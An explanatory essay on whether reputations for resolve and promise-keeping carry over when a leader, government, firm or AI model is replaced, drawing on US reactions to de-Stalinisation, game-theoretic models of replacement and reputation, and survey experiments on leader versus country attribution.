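# Whether Reputations Survive a Change of Leader or Government, and What Follows for Successor AI Models

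## What a reputation is and who can hold one

A reputation is what observers believe about how an actor is likely to behave, based on how it has behaved before. Lenders use reputations to decide whether to buy a government's bonds, and generals use them to guess whether a rival will fight. Reputations are harder to use after a new president or owner takes over. The successor inherits the old name and promises, but everyone who dealt with the predecessor has to work out how much of what they learned still applies. Political scientists, economists and lawyers have studied this problem mostly in governments, where leaders change while the state remains. It now arises in a new form when companies replace one AI model with another.

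### Moscow after Stalin

Joseph Stalin died on 5 March 1953, after some three decades in power, and the small group of lieutenants who took over the Soviet Union let his name fade slowly. By January 1954, according to the CIA briefing paper *Soviet Destruction of Stalin Myth* (1956), official tributes presented him as a continuer of Lenin's work and no longer as a genius equal to Lenin. On the night of 24 February 1956, the party leader Nikita Khrushchev told a closed session of the Communist Party's Twentieth Congress about Stalin's crimes, including the execution of loyal party members and army officers. Charles Bohlen, the US ambassador, heard a rumour of the speech at a French embassy reception on 10 March. According to the USC Center on Public Diplomacy, the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, briefed the president's National Security Council on 22 March.

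Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, cite the record of that council meeting. Officials there wondered whether the Soviet leaders hoped to look respectable abroad by making "a complete break with the past". Much of what Americans had learned about Moscow under Stalin was out of date if the break was real, but not if it was for show.

Most officials leaned towards the old expectations. In a State Department intelligence report of March 1956, *The Twentieth Congress of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union*, analysts observed that Stalin's successors had attacked him without questioning his basic state policies. On 3 April the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said that the downgrading of Stalin did not in itself show that the regime had changed. His reason, quoted in Ullrich (2014), *American Perceptions of Destalinisation and Leadership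 Change in the Soviet Union, 1953-56*, was that "a dictatorship is a dictatorship whether it be that of one man or several". Guidance to US posts abroad, reproduced in part in the National Archives' *Khrushchev’s Secret Speech, 1956* (2020), was headed "Discrediting Stalin does not Destroy Stalinism".

Others read the same events differently. Richard Davis, of the State Department's planning staff, thought the Soviet turn to "peaceful coexistence" was meant to last and made a return to Stalin's style of rule less likely. Bohlen believed the new leaders really shared power. George Kennan, a former diplomat who was advising the CIA, suspected they had killed Stalin or hastened his death, and were discrediting him to protect themselves.

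The public statements are weak evidence of what these officials believed, because they were also writing propaganda and had good reason to deny Moscow credit. Dulles told senators in February that the Soviet leaders were altering their system, while he still insisted elsewhere that nothing basic had changed. Ullrich concludes that a fixed belief that the Soviet leaders were Stalinists kept officials from revising their view for three years, and that Dulles and President Eisenhower had given up that belief by the end of 1956.

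Two things made it hard to judge whether the Soviet leadership had really changed after Stalin, and both recur when a new leader takes over. Khrushchev and his colleagues had been Stalin's accomplices, so a new leader did not mean a new set of people. They also stood to gain from seeming different from Stalin, so their denunciations of him were weak evidence that they were.

### The terms

A leader's *track record* consists of the past acts that observers saw, such as Stalin's purges and his occupation of Eastern Europe. A *reputation* is the belief that observers form from those acts. Observers can disagree about the same record, so one actor may have several reputations at once, as Renshon and colleagues point out.

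A reputation is always for something in particular, such as carrying out threats, being honest or standing by allies. *Reputation as a Means of Deterrence and Compellence*, a column from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, distinguishes reputation from popularity. In *The limits of reputation on compliance*, Brewster (2009) gives the example of a government that keeps every treaty it signs but still looks like a poor global citizen because it declines to join the important ones.

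*Resolve* is the willingness to bear the costs of conflict instead of backing down. The political scientist Jonathan Mercer defines it as the extent to which a state will risk war to achieve its objectives, a definition discussed by a contributor to War on the Rocks. Suppose two governments with equal navies claim the same island. The one that would accept a naval war over it has more resolve, but nobody can tell which one that is by counting ships. Rivals know least about the resolve of a new leader, and this is the starting point of what Scott Wolford calls the turnover trap.

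Game theorists call an actor's hidden disposition its *type*. In the model that Renshon and colleagues use, a defender faces a possible challenge in each of two rounds. Every defender would most like not to be challenged. If challenged, an ordinary defender prefers to back down, while an "intrinsically honorable" one prefers to resist. The challenger cannot see the defender's type and has to judge it from past behaviour.

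That gives the ordinary defender a reason to pretend. If it resists early, later challengers may take it for the honourable type and stay away. Pretending is worthwhile only if the parties meet repeatedly, the defender cares enough about later rounds, and challengers think it likely enough that honourable types exist. A shopkeeper who never gives refunds to customers who shout may hate giving in, or may want to discourage the next customer from shouting. The record looks the same in both cases, so it is evidence of the shopkeeper's type but not proof.

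Renshon and colleagues measure how much observers learn from such a record as the difference between two probabilities:

θ = P(stands firm now | stood firm before) − P(stands firm now | backed down before)

If observers would put the chance of resistance at 70% after a firm stand and at 40% after a retreat, θ is the difference, 30 percentage points. If θ is zero, they have learned nothing from the record. Most questions about turnover are about how much θ shrinks when a different person is in charge in the second round.

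*Turnover* is the replacement of whoever makes the decisions. It can result from an election, a coup, a company takeover or a death in office. It comes in degrees. Stalin's death, for example, removed one man but left the party and most of his lieutenants in place.

A *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. When Bohlen spoke to Soviet officials, he was an agent and the US government was his principal. Anyone who accepts a promise from an agent has to ask whether the principal backs it. A change of principal can put the promise in doubt even when the agent keeps the same job.

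### Jervis's question

In 1982 the political scientist Robert Jervis asked in *Deterrence and Perception* whether reputation attaches to the decision-maker, the regime or the country. If one president acts boldly, do other leaders draw conclusions only about that president, or do they expect the same resolve from successors? He also asked whether a revolution erases a country's reputation, whether observers who see one capitalist democracy run high risks expect others to do the same, and how fast reputations decay. He judged that scholars had neither a good theory nor solid evidence on any of these questions.

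Jervis was also unsure how much a general reputation for resolve matters compared with the stakes of the moment. A threat of war is believable after a grave provocation but hardly believable after a small insult, whoever makes it. Even a well-known record can support opposite predictions. Foreign governments might expect the United States to back down over Berlin because it lost in Vietnam, or to fight because it had spent years fighting over a country of little intrinsic value to it.

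Renshon and colleagues found that researchers had mostly assumed an answer to the question of who holds a reputation. Of 42 prominent works on reputation from a Google Scholar search, 69% treated the country as the holder and 21% the leader. More than a third of the works in the country group never said so outright. These shares don't show how observers assign reputations. The team's own survey experiments suggest that people attach reputations to leaders and countries at the same time.

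### Inference, obligation and incentive

Jervis asked about *inference*, or whether observers judge the new holder by the old record. This is easy to confuse with two other questions. *Obligation* is whether the law binds the successor to the predecessor's promise. *Incentive* is whether the person now in charge has a reason to care about the consequences, including those that come after they leave.

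Brewster criticizes theories in which states obey international law to protect their reputations, distinguishing what foreign audiences infer from what governments have an incentive to do. Audiences may well blame the state as a whole for a broken treaty, but the government that decides to break it will leave office while the state continues to bear the consequences. A government with two years left may consider only the consequences in those two years. So a reputation can be firmly attached to a country and still do little to restrain the people running it.

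The answers can differ widely, as an invented case shows. The mayor of a port town signs a contract that fixes a shipping company's harbour fees for ten years. She also promises the fishermen of a neighbouring village, in a speech, that they can keep mooring for free. In the third year she loses an election to a man who campaigned on raising more money from the harbour.

The shipping company's managers expect the new mayor to raise the fees, despite the old mayor's record, because he has said he will and his party did so the last time it held the town hall. The old mayor's promise still binds the town, because she signed the contract in the town's name and the local courts enforce such contracts. The new mayor has little reason of his own to respect it, since he plans to retire after one term and the town will not need another shipping company for a decade.

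Five mayors in a row have let the fishermen moor for free, so they expect the sixth to do the same. No law obliges him to, because a speech is not legally binding. But the fishermen's relatives vote in the town, and his party needs their votes in next spring's council election, so he keeps the moorings free.

A manager at the shipping company has to decide this month whether to build a warehouse on the quay. Her lawyer tells her the contract is sound, so she knows she can sue and probably win. She also needs to know whether the new mayor will charge the agreed fee without a lawsuit, and a sound contract doesn't guarantee that.

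### Who can hold a reputation

Renshon and colleagues allow that almost anything that shapes conduct can have a reputation, including a ruling group, a clan, an army or an institution. They add that "the country" is shorthand for a set of people and institutions that tend to outlast any one leader. Six possible holders cover most cases in politics and business, and a different kind of change makes each one's record a poor guide to its future conduct.

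| Bearer | A record that might belong to it | What makes the record a poor guide |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | A president has refused every ultimatum | The president leaves office |
| Party | A party has cut tariffs each time it governed | A rival party wins, or a new faction takes control |
| Ministry | Treasury officials have paid bondholders on time under many ministers | A purge or reorganisation of the staff |
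| State | Judges have enforced foreign contracts for a century | A revolution or a new constitution |
| Firm | An insurer has settled claims promptly | A takeover or a change of management |
| Model | An AI model has kept to its instructions over thousands of tasks | The developer retrains it or substitutes another |

Anyone deciding whether to trust a promise needs to consider the reputation of a person or institution that will still be in place when the promise falls due. A lender who credits the president for prompt payments that treasury officials were responsible for will panic needlessly at an election. The opposite mistake, crediting the treasury for what the president did, will lead the lender to trust a new president because of a predecessor's record.

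How hard a bad reputation is to repair also depends on what observers blame for it. Brewster's example is the complaint that the Bush administration damaged the United States' reputation for keeping international law through its treatment of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. If foreign governments attribute that treatment to the administration's views, a new administration with different views can repair the reputation fairly easily. If they attribute it to what American voters will support, repair requires a series of elections in which voters choose more moderate leaders. If they blame a constitution that gives presidents wide freedom in wartime, only constitutional change or a long history of restraint can repair the reputation.

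Reputation may do little to keep governments honest, whether it attaches to the leader or to the state. When observers blame only the leader, voters can get rid of a bad reputation by voting the leader out, which weakens the motive to protect it. A reputation that belongs wholly to the state lasts much longer, but Brewster notes that a government can hardly change it during its own term, so it also gives the people in office little reason to behave well.

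Whether to attach a reputation to a leader or to the government depends first on who makes the decisions. In declassified files, Renshon and colleagues found American officials trying to weigh the forceful personalities of Stalin and Khrushchev against the party system around them. A US record of a conversation from around 1960 describes Khrushchev as lacking the arbitrary control that Stalin had held. If that was right, Stalin's record was largely his own and lost much of its predictive value when he died, while Khrushchev's conduct was a better guide to what his colleagues would do after him.

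AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, raise the same question because a company can replace the model inside an agent while the agent keeps its name, accounts and customers. People who trusted the agent because of its record must then decide whether that record belonged to the old model, the developer that trained it or the principal the agent acts for.

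## How much a predecessor's record tells observers about a successor

To forecast how a new officeholder will behave, observers have to judge what the predecessor's record revealed about the predecessor and how likely the successor is to be the same sort of person. They can do both with simple arithmetic.

### From a record to a forecast

Suppose office-holders come in two types. A firm type keeps every promise, and an ordinary type keeps a promise half the time. Observers know that 30% of potential office-holders are firm, but they cannot tell whether the current one is.

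The holder now keeps five promises in a row. A firm type would certainly do this, and an ordinary type would do it with probability (1/2)⁵, or 1/32. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(firm | five promises kept) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 1/32) = 0.93

A single broken promise takes the belief to 0, because a firm type never breaks one.

Then the holder leaves. *Persistence*, written λ, is the probability that the successor has the predecessor's type instead of a fresh draw from the pool of candidates. A fresh draw is firm with probability 0.3, so

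belief about the successor = λ × belief about the predecessor + (1 − λ) × 0.3

| | Belief after five kept promises | Belief after one broken promise |
|---|---|---|
| Same holder stays | 0.93 | 0 |
| Successor, λ = 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Successor, λ = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Successor, λ = 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Turnover therefore pulls both good and bad reputations towards the average. A successor to an excellent leader starts with less trust than that leader had, while a successor to a promise-breaker regains some of the trust the promise-breaker lost.

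Observers mostly care whether the next promise will be kept. If the same holder stays, the chance is 97% after the good record and 50% after the bad one, a gap of 47 percentage points. This gap is the same kind of difference as θ, which measures how much observers learn from past behaviour. Turnover multiplies the gap by λ, reducing it to 42 points at λ = 0.9 and 23 points at λ = 0.5.

An inherited reputation also fades quickly once the successor starts to act. At λ = 0.5, observers' belief in the successor starts at 0.62 or 0.15, depending on the predecessor. If the successor then keeps five promises, the belief rises to 0.98 or 0.85, respectively. The predecessor's record matters most in the first months, when observers have little other evidence.

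### What makes a successor resemble a predecessor

λ measures how much a successor resembles the predecessor beyond what the pool of candidates would lead observers to expect. It equals the chance that the successor is firm when the predecessor was firm, minus the chance when the predecessor was ordinary. At λ = 0.5 those chances are 65% and 15%. A high λ does not mean that successors are good. If a strict appointments board made sure 90% of candidates were firm, observers would trust almost any newcomer, but they would learn little more from the last holder's record.

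Common selection raises λ when the same people choose the predecessor and the successor, and outsiders are unsure what those people want. Directors who deliberately hired one scrupulous chief executive will probably look for another, so her record is evidence of what they want. But voters who throw out a president for breaking promises may look for someone unlike him, and then his bad record should slightly raise expectations of his successor. The formula doesn't cover this case, because under it a bad record can never raise the belief about a successor above the average.

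A predecessor's record is a better guide to a successor when both come from the same party, because a party's leaders tend to answer to the same members and donors. It is also a better guide when institutions rather than individual leaders make the decisions, which is why some political scientists argue that reputations follow whoever had influence over the decision. Shared training has the same effect, since officers from one academy or officials from one ministry pick up similar habits.

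In *International Reputation with Changing Resolve*, Sartori (2016) expects a state's resolve, or willingness to fight, to persist more when its regime is stable, and perhaps more in stable autocracies than in stable democracies, where public opinion can shift. She also expects resolve to persist in long rivalries and in runs of similar disputes, such as a colonial power's quarrels over decolonisation, and to persist less when military technology is changing fast. She proposes these factors for building a measure of persistence and has not tested them.

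### Why a reputation wears out when types never change

The ordinary type in the worked example keeps or breaks promises at random, like a coin toss, whereas a real office-holder chooses, partly by considering what observers will think. Game theorists study this choice with models in which a long-lived player, such as a company, deals with a series of short-lived ones, such as customers who each buy once but can see the public record.

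In a standard example, a company chooses high or low effort while a customer chooses a customised or a standard product. Low effort earns the company 1 more than high effort, whichever product the customer buys. Customers want the customised product only if they expect high effort. The company earns 2 a round if it chooses high effort and customers buy the customised product, but only 1 if it chooses low effort and they buy the standard one.

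Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, asked how long a company can benefit from a reputation for hard work in games of this kind. They assumed that the company's type is fixed at the start. It either always works hard or is ordinary and does whatever is most profitable. Customers see only the results, which can be bad despite hard work or good despite slacking. Over many rounds, though, customers can infer the company's effort from the share of good results.

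Under these assumptions, an ordinary company always loses its reputation in the end. If it worked hard in every round, exactly as the hard-working type does, customers would learn nothing from its results. A bad result would then do it no harm, so it would have no reason to work hard. It must therefore slack some of the time, and customers gradually learn from its results that it is not the hard-working type. When they are nearly sure that it is, one bad result barely changes their minds, so a single lapse does the company little harm, but many lapses eventually reveal its type.

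The argument depends on customers having only noisy information about the company's effort. If they could see effort directly, one lapse would expose the company at once, and they could respond by never trusting it again. The threat of this can sustain a reputation forever.

Earlier work by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed that a very patient player can expect close to the best possible payoff if observers think there is even a small chance that it is the committed type. Cripps and colleagues point out that this concerns the average payoff as calculated at the start, so it is compatible with their own result. The gains come early and do not last. They concluded that a model of lasting reputations needs something that keeps renewing observers' uncertainty about the player's type.

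### How a chance of replacement keeps reputations alive

*Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson 2013), a survey of the field, gives the example of a regular customer who has an unusually bad dinner at a restaurant. She may suspect that something there has changed, instead of concluding that all her earlier good dinners were luck. The obvious possibility is that someone there has been replaced.

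In most of these models observers cannot see the replacement happen, as when an owner sells a shop together with its name. In each round the old holder stays with probability λ, and with probability 1 − λ someone new takes over, with a type drawn afresh. Observers therefore have to apply the persistence formula in every round. In the worked example, with λ = 0.9, a broken promise lowers the belief that the holder is firm to 0.03 instead of 0, because a new, firm holder may have just arrived. The belief never rises past about 0.86, even after an endless run of kept promises, because the current holder may be a new, ordinary one.

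#### The ceiling

In a model that Mailath and Samuelson published in 2001 and simplify in the survey, the ceiling is what makes a company work. Here a company is either ordinary or inept, and an inept one never works hard. Customers pay what they expect the product to be worth, so an ordinary company wants to show that it isn't inept. Always working hard is an equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by changing its behaviour alone, if the cost of effort is small enough:

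cost of effort ≤ δ × λ × (ρH − ρL) × (price after a good result − price after a bad result)

Here δ is the weight the company puts on the next round relative to this one, ρH is the chance of a good result after high effort, and ρL is the chance after low effort.

If nobody is ever replaced, a long run of good results makes customers almost certain that the company is ordinary. Good and bad results then lead to nearly the same price, so the company loses its reason to work hard. Replacement prevents this by keeping customers a little worried that the company might go bad, and paradoxically the company can benefit from that worry.

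Too much replacement is just as harmful. If a new company took over in every round, customers could learn nothing about it from the last result. They would pay the same price after good and bad results, so no company would bother to work.

#### The floor

The floor matters to a player who has already lost its reputation. Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations*, assumed unseen replacement at a fixed rate and asked what payoff a self-interested long-lived player could count on, even after the worst possible history. In the version that Mailath and Samuelson give, the guarantee depends on a single number:

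x = −(1 − δ) ln[(1 − λ)μ] − ln λ

The share of committed types in the pool is μ. When x is 0, the player is guaranteed what it could earn if it were able to bind itself to good behaviour, which is 2 in the product example. The guarantee weakens as x grows.

The guarantee is strongest when replacement is uncommon but not negligible, because x is larger at both extremes. Observers' belief can never fall below (1 − λ)μ. If replacement is extremely rare, this floor is close to zero and a disgraced player needs a very long time to win observers back. If replacement is common, the last term, −ln λ, is large because new holders keep making old evidence worthless. With δ = 0.99 and μ = 0.3, x is 0.15 if the chance of replacement in each round is one in a million, 0.07 if it is 1%, 0.14 if it is 10% and 0.71 if it is 50%.

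If nobody is ever replaced, x is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds, which is consistent with what Cripps and colleagues found. Ekmekci and colleagues show that reputations can be permanent in the limit as players become very patient and replacement becomes rare, provided replacement does not become rare too fast.

#### Building and spending

A permanent reputation in this sense can still rise and fall. Mailath and Samuelson adapt a model by Christopher Phelan in which customers see effort perfectly but do not see replacements. With λ = 0.9 again and a pool in which 30% of companies always work hard, a company that has just slacked has a reputation of 0.03. Four rounds of hard work in a row raise it to 0.08, 0.18, 0.36 and then 0.67. An ordinary company works hard with probability 48% when its reputation is 0.03 and 22% when it is 0.36. At 0.67 it always slacks, and its reputation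 drops back to 0.03.

*Reputations and Change in International Relations* (Baser 2024) finds a similar pattern among states. In its model, a state's resolve can change without its audience noticing, so the audience gives states with poor reputations the benefit of the doubt, which makes a damaged reputation worth repairing. States with good reputations are more tempted to use them up, so reputation restrains states with poor reputations most.

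Any record is harder to interpret because, as Baser points out, a state's conduct can change with its reputation even if its resolve and the stakes stay the same. Someone who sees a reliable government break a promise may suspect that a new faction has taken charge, when in fact the same people have decided to use up the trust they had earned.

### When resolve changes between disputes

Sartori's model shows the effect of partial persistence when a wrong guess leads to war. A challenger and a defender bargain over a territory in two successive disputes. In each dispute, the challenger makes one offer, and the defender accepts it or fights. Only the defender knows whether it is resolute. With probability *s*, between one half and one, its resolve is the same in both disputes. An *s* of 0.75 is equivalent to a λ of 0.5 when a fresh draw is equally likely to be resolute or irresolute.

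For example, suppose the territory is worth 100, and war is worth 70 to a resolute defender, 20 to an irresolute one and nothing to the challenger. In the second dispute, the challenger can offer 70, which any defender accepts, and keep 30. If it offers 20 instead, an irresolute defender accepts and the challenger keeps 80, but a resolute defender goes to war. Offering 70 is better only if the probability that the defender is resolute is above 62.5% (50/80).

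Suppose the defender fought in the first dispute, proving it was resolute then, and the challenger believes it is resolute now with probability *s*. Unless *s* is above 0.625, the challenger makes the low offer anyway, so having fought does not help the defender. In cases like this, political scientists who say that credibility depends on the circumstances of each dispute, and not on past behaviour, are right.

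Sartori found that above that threshold, more persistence makes reputations less likely to form. Fighting proves resolve only if an irresolute defender would have taken the offer. An irresolute defender that takes the offer reveals its weakness and gives up a reputation that would be worth 50 to it in the next dispute, if it is still irresolute then. The challenger's offer has to make up for that loss. If the defender values the second dispute at 90% of the first, the lowest offer it will take is 20 + 0.9 × *s* × 50, which is about 49 when *s* is 0.65 and about 63 when *s* is 0.95.

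Meanwhile the offer that every defender would accept falls from 86 to 72, so the challenger's saving from making the low offer instead falls from about 37 to about 10. When the saving is small, the challenger more often makes the offer that every defender accepts, so nobody learns which defenders were resolute.

The chance that a state's resolve will change also explains why strong states care about their reputations. A resolute defender in this model gets 70 in the second dispute with or without a reputation, because it is equally happy to fight. The reputation helps only if its resolve has weakened by then. Sartori's example is China's shelling of islands off its coast in 1954, when Mao Zedong feared that international trends were turning against him and hoped, unsuccessfully, to signal that China would not accept an alliance between Taiwan and the United States.

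Reputations also form less often when the observers change. A challenger that expects to face the same defender again is more willing to risk a low offer, because it can use what it learns. If a different challenger will handle the next dispute, that benefit goes to someone else.

The model fits earlier findings that past behaviour matters most between the same adversaries and within the same region. Sartori says that she knew of those findings beforehand, so they cannot count as a test of it. Her paper is an unpublished manuscript that builds on John Kennan's bargaining model from labour economics. She leaves open why a state's resolve changes. The reason could be a new leader, a new adversary or a shift in public opinion, all of which would have the same effect in the model.

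### When observers choose the turnover

In the models so far, holders leave by chance, but voters and company boards often remove them because of their record. Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025), in *Replacement and Reputation*, study voters who see noisy evidence of an incumbent's effort and decide each period whether to keep him. Good politicians always work, while opportunists like being in office but dislike effort. Every newcomer is an independent draw from the same pool, so λ is zero and voters learn nothing about a successor from the old incumbent's record.

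The threat of removal can be enough to make every opportunist work, if effort is cheap, evidence is accurate and politicians are patient. When the evidence is simply a pass or a fail, the condition is

δ ≥ κ / [p − (1 − p)(1 − κ)]

where κ is the cost of effort as a share of the benefit of holding office for one period and *p* is the accuracy of the evidence. If κ is 0.3 and the evidence is right 80% of the time, δ has to be at least 0.45. If it is right only 60% of the time, δ has to be at least 0.94.

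When the condition holds, there is an equilibrium in which everyone always works, but there are also equilibria in which opportunists keep returning to office and shirking forever. When it fails, incentives are too weak to keep opportunists working all the time in any equilibrium, yet every equilibrium ends with a good politician permanently in office. Selection produces this outcome because opportunists eventually reveal themselves and voters remove them, while each good politician has some chance of earning a reputation so high that voters never again risk a newcomer. The result depends on voters considering only the current period and on politicians' types never changing.

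In all the bad equilibria, voters sometimes dismiss an incumbent who is more likely than average to be good. This can be sensible. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the incumbent is good, and that an opportunist at this point in his career would work only 10% of the time. Voters then expect effort with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 55%. If a newcomer has a 30% chance of being good but a new opportunist would work half the time, they expect 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 65%, so they do better to choose the newcomer despite the weaker reputation. To predict conduct, observers need to estimate both how likely the officeholder is to be good and how an opportunist would behave in that position.

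### Reputation without hidden types

Some game theorists model reputation without hidden types. Mailath and Samuelson describe an approach in which a reputation is only a name for a pattern of expected behaviour. For example, two traders who know each other's motives perfectly can cooperate for years because each expects the other to stop cooperating for ever after one betrayal. People would say that each trader had a reputation for honesty, even though nobody had learned anything about either trader's character.

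If reputations work this way, the persistence formula can mislead. The mayors who let the fishermen moor for free in the invented port town may have had very different characters, but each needed the votes of the fishermen's relatives. People expect free mooring from whoever is mayor, and that expectation can pass undiminished to the next mayor even when λ for character is zero. It can also disappear suddenly, with no change in anyone's character, if people come to believe that a new mayor means a new start.

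The weakness of this approach is that it allows almost any outcome. In the product example without hidden types, a sufficiently patient company can earn any average payoff between 1 and 2 in some equilibrium. Nothing in the theory gives customers a reason to expect hard work next time, however often the company has worked hard before. Adding even a small chance of a committed type removes the equilibria in which a very patient company earns close to 1. Hidden types therefore explain why past conduct should change expectations, while the approach without them has to assume that it does.

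How much a predecessor's record tells observers about a successor depends a good deal on whether the observers can act together. Mailath and Samuelson note that in their model of ordinary and inept companies, customers could get high effort even if they were certain of a company's type, by jointly refusing to pay more than the low-effort price for a few rounds after each bad result. They set such equilibria aside because they have in mind many customers who each see only their own results. Holders of a government's bonds all learn of a missed payment at the same time, so they could coordinate a punishment much more easily than a restaurant's customers could. They may therefore still expect repayment after a change of minister, even if they doubt the new minister's character.

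## Whether observers attach resolve to the leader or the country

In theory, the more observers expect a successor to resemble their predecessor, the more weight they should give the predecessor's record. Real observers may not reason this way. Renshon and colleagues ran two survey experiments on how people judge a country's resolve after its leader changes.

Under the theory of *influence-specific reputation*, people attach a reputation mainly to whoever has the most influence over the decision. A dictator's record should therefore lose more of its predictive value when he leaves than the record of a leader who needed a party committee's agreement. The effect should also vary by policy. Democratic leaders usually have more control over national security than over monetary policy, so a new president should change foreign expectations about military threats more than expectations about interest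 rates.

To test the theory, they split θ, the difference that a past firm stand makes to the expected chance of another one, into two parts:

country-specific part = θ when the leader has changed

leader-specific part = θ when the leader is the same − θ when the leader has changed

Suppose a past firm stand raises estimates of resolve by 50 percentage points if the same leader is still in charge, and by 30 if a new one has taken over. Then 30 points are country-specific and 20 are leader-specific. If the theory is right, the leader-specific part should be larger for powerful leaders than for weak ones.

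### An invented dispute and a realistic one

In August 2014 the team recruited 1,804 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each respondent read about a serious dispute over territory between Country A and Country B. The team varied four details at random:

- Country A had either stood firm or given in during its last two crises with Country B.
- Either A's current leader or the previous one had been in charge at the time.
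- Experts said that A's leader had either "complete" or "very little" control over foreign policy.
- A was stronger than B, weaker than B or about equal.

This made 24 versions of the story. Respondents then estimated how likely A was to back down, using a five-step scale with steps of 20 percentage points each.

On average, observers put the chance that A would stand firm at 35% if it had given in before and at 80% if it had stood firm, a difference (θ) of 45 points. A's record mattered whatever the balance of power, though somewhat less when A was stronger (about 40 points) than when it was weaker (about 47). A change of leader removed only part of this effect. When the leader had complete control, θ was 51 points if the same leader was still in office and 28 if a new one had taken over.

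People who know almost nothing else about a country might rely heavily on the few facts they are given. In February 2015 the team therefore repeated the experiment with 3,177 new respondents and a detailed crisis between the United States and Iran, adapted from a war game at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In the scenario, Iran has walked out of nuclear talks and blamed the United States for covert attacks, including a bombing at a nuclear site. Terrorists backed by Iran have killed American tourists and scientists, and the US navy has blockaded the Strait of Hormuz. Respondents could now draw on their existing opinions of Iran, but its record still raised the estimated chance that it would stand firm from 32% to 66%.

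The accepted manuscript gives the country-specific part of the effect in the Iran experiment as 38 points, which cannot be right. That part is the effect when the leader is new, and it must be smaller than the overall effect of 34 points, which also includes cases where the leader stayed and the effect was larger. The manuscript's regression table gives the country-specific part as 1.495 steps on the scale, or about 30 points. The effect was about 7 points larger when the leader had stayed, so the two cases average 34.

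The table below applies the same conversion to the other results. Some figures differ by a point from those in the manuscript's text, which gives the leader-specific part for a powerful Iranian leader as 11.

| Experiment and leader | θ, same leader | θ, new leader | Leader-specific part | Share of θ that survives a change of leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented dispute, weak leader | 55 | 39 | 16 | 70% |
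| Invented dispute, powerful leader | 52 | 28 | 24 | 54% |
| Iran, weak leader | 36 | 31 | 5 | 87% |
| Iran, powerful leader | 39 | 29 | 10 | 74% |

Respondents attributed resolve to both the leader and the country, but more to the country. Renshon and colleagues put the leader-specific part at about half the size of the country-specific part. This holds for the invented dispute, where the averages were 18 points for the leader and 35 for the country, but in the Iran experiment the leader-specific part was only about a quarter the size of the country-specific part.

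### What a leader's power changes

While the same leader stayed in office, respondents learned about as much from a weak leader's record as from a powerful one's. The leader's power mattered mostly after a change of leader, when less of a powerful leader's record than of a weak leader's carried over to the successor. If respondents were using the persistence formula, the last column of the table would be their estimate of λ, the chance that the successor has the predecessor's type.

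The leader-specific part was larger for powerful leaders in both experiments, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The difference was about 7 or 8 points in the invented dispute, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way, and about 6 points in the Iran experiment, with a margin of about 5.

Two findings fit the theory less neatly. In the simple model in Renshon and colleagues' appendix, the departure of an all-powerful leader erases the existing reputation, because the successor's type is drawn anew. Yet respondents who read that the leader had "complete" control still carried over 28 points to the next leader. Other respondents gave personal reputations to leaders who had "very little" control. Renshon and colleagues reply that the model assumes extreme levels of influence, and that a more realistic one would let leaders and elites share the decision.

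Respondents may also have assumed that a country tends to choose similar leaders, or concluded from the two earlier crises that Country A badly wanted the territory, which its next leader would presumably want too. The experiments cannot separate these explanations, because the team did not vary how alike successive leaders were or how much the territory was worth.

In the regression table for the invented dispute, respondents thought a new powerful leader was about 20 points more likely to stand firm than one who had personally given in twice. After two firm stands, they thought a new powerful leader was only about 3 points less likely to stand firm than the one who had made them. A country with a poor reputation therefore gained much more from replacing its leader than a country with a good reputation lost. The scale may explain some of this gap, since many respondents chose the top step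 after a record of firm stands, leaving little room for a familiar leader to score higher than a new one. In the Iran experiment, the gain and the loss were each about 5 points.

### How far the experiments apply to governments

The respondents were American volunteers, with an average age of 32 in the first experiment, and their only stake was a 40-cent bonus for remembering the story. They read the history as a plain statement that the country had or had not given in, followed by a summary of the main points. In the first experiment, 82% later recalled all four details correctly. Diplomats, by contrast, have to work from decades of ambiguous events, and they often disagree about whether a compromise was a retreat.

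Renshon and colleagues accept that the size of the effects may not carry over to real crises. They say the experiments are better evidence of whether an effect exists and of its direction. They also think the true effects could be larger, because officials have more at stake and pay closer attention. In the Iran story, the description of the leader's influence made a difference even though it took up only about 5% of the words.

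The wording may have changed more than the team intended. In the first experiment, respondents who read that Country A's leader had complete control rated the country about 2 points less democratic on a scale from −10 to 10, so they might have been reacting to the idea of a dictatorship in general. But in the Iran experiment, the leader-specific part was still larger for powerful leaders, even though the description of the leader's influence made no clear difference to how democratic people thought Iran was. Beliefs about democracy are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

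The evidence on officials is thinner. Renshon and colleagues cite a study by Renshon and two other political scientists in which members of Israel's parliament judged resolve much as a representative sample of Israeli citizens did. Renshon and colleagues expect officials to reason more carefully than the public, and so to follow the influence theory more closely. But they concede that powerful people may be more inclined to see individuals behind events. Officials who attribute every foreign country's conduct to its leader would pay less attention to how much control each leader has.

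### Once the new leader starts to act

The new leaders in these experiments had not yet done anything, but the political scientist Danielle Lupton studied how observers judge leaders who have begun to speak and act. In experiments for her dissertation, *Leaders, Perceptions, and Reputations for Resolve* (2014), participants chose which facts to read, and they sought out information about the leader ahead of information about the state. Early impressions strongly affected later ones. She later developed the argument in her book *Reputation for Resolve*.

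According to the forum in *Roundtable Review 14-12* (Debs, Blankenship and colleagues, 2023), participants in one of the book's experiments judged a new leader largely by what that leader said and did, whatever the predecessor's reputation. The state's past behaviour also affected their judgments, but less. Lupton also expects people to judge a leader's weak response more harshly when the state's reputation has led them to expect firmness.

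Renshon and colleagues found that respondents attached more resolve to the country than to the leader, but their respondents had only the old record to go on, while Lupton's could also see what the new leader was doing. The two sets of experiments are consistent if people form a first guess from the country's past and then replace it with a judgment based on the leader's own behaviour, as the persistence formula implies they should.

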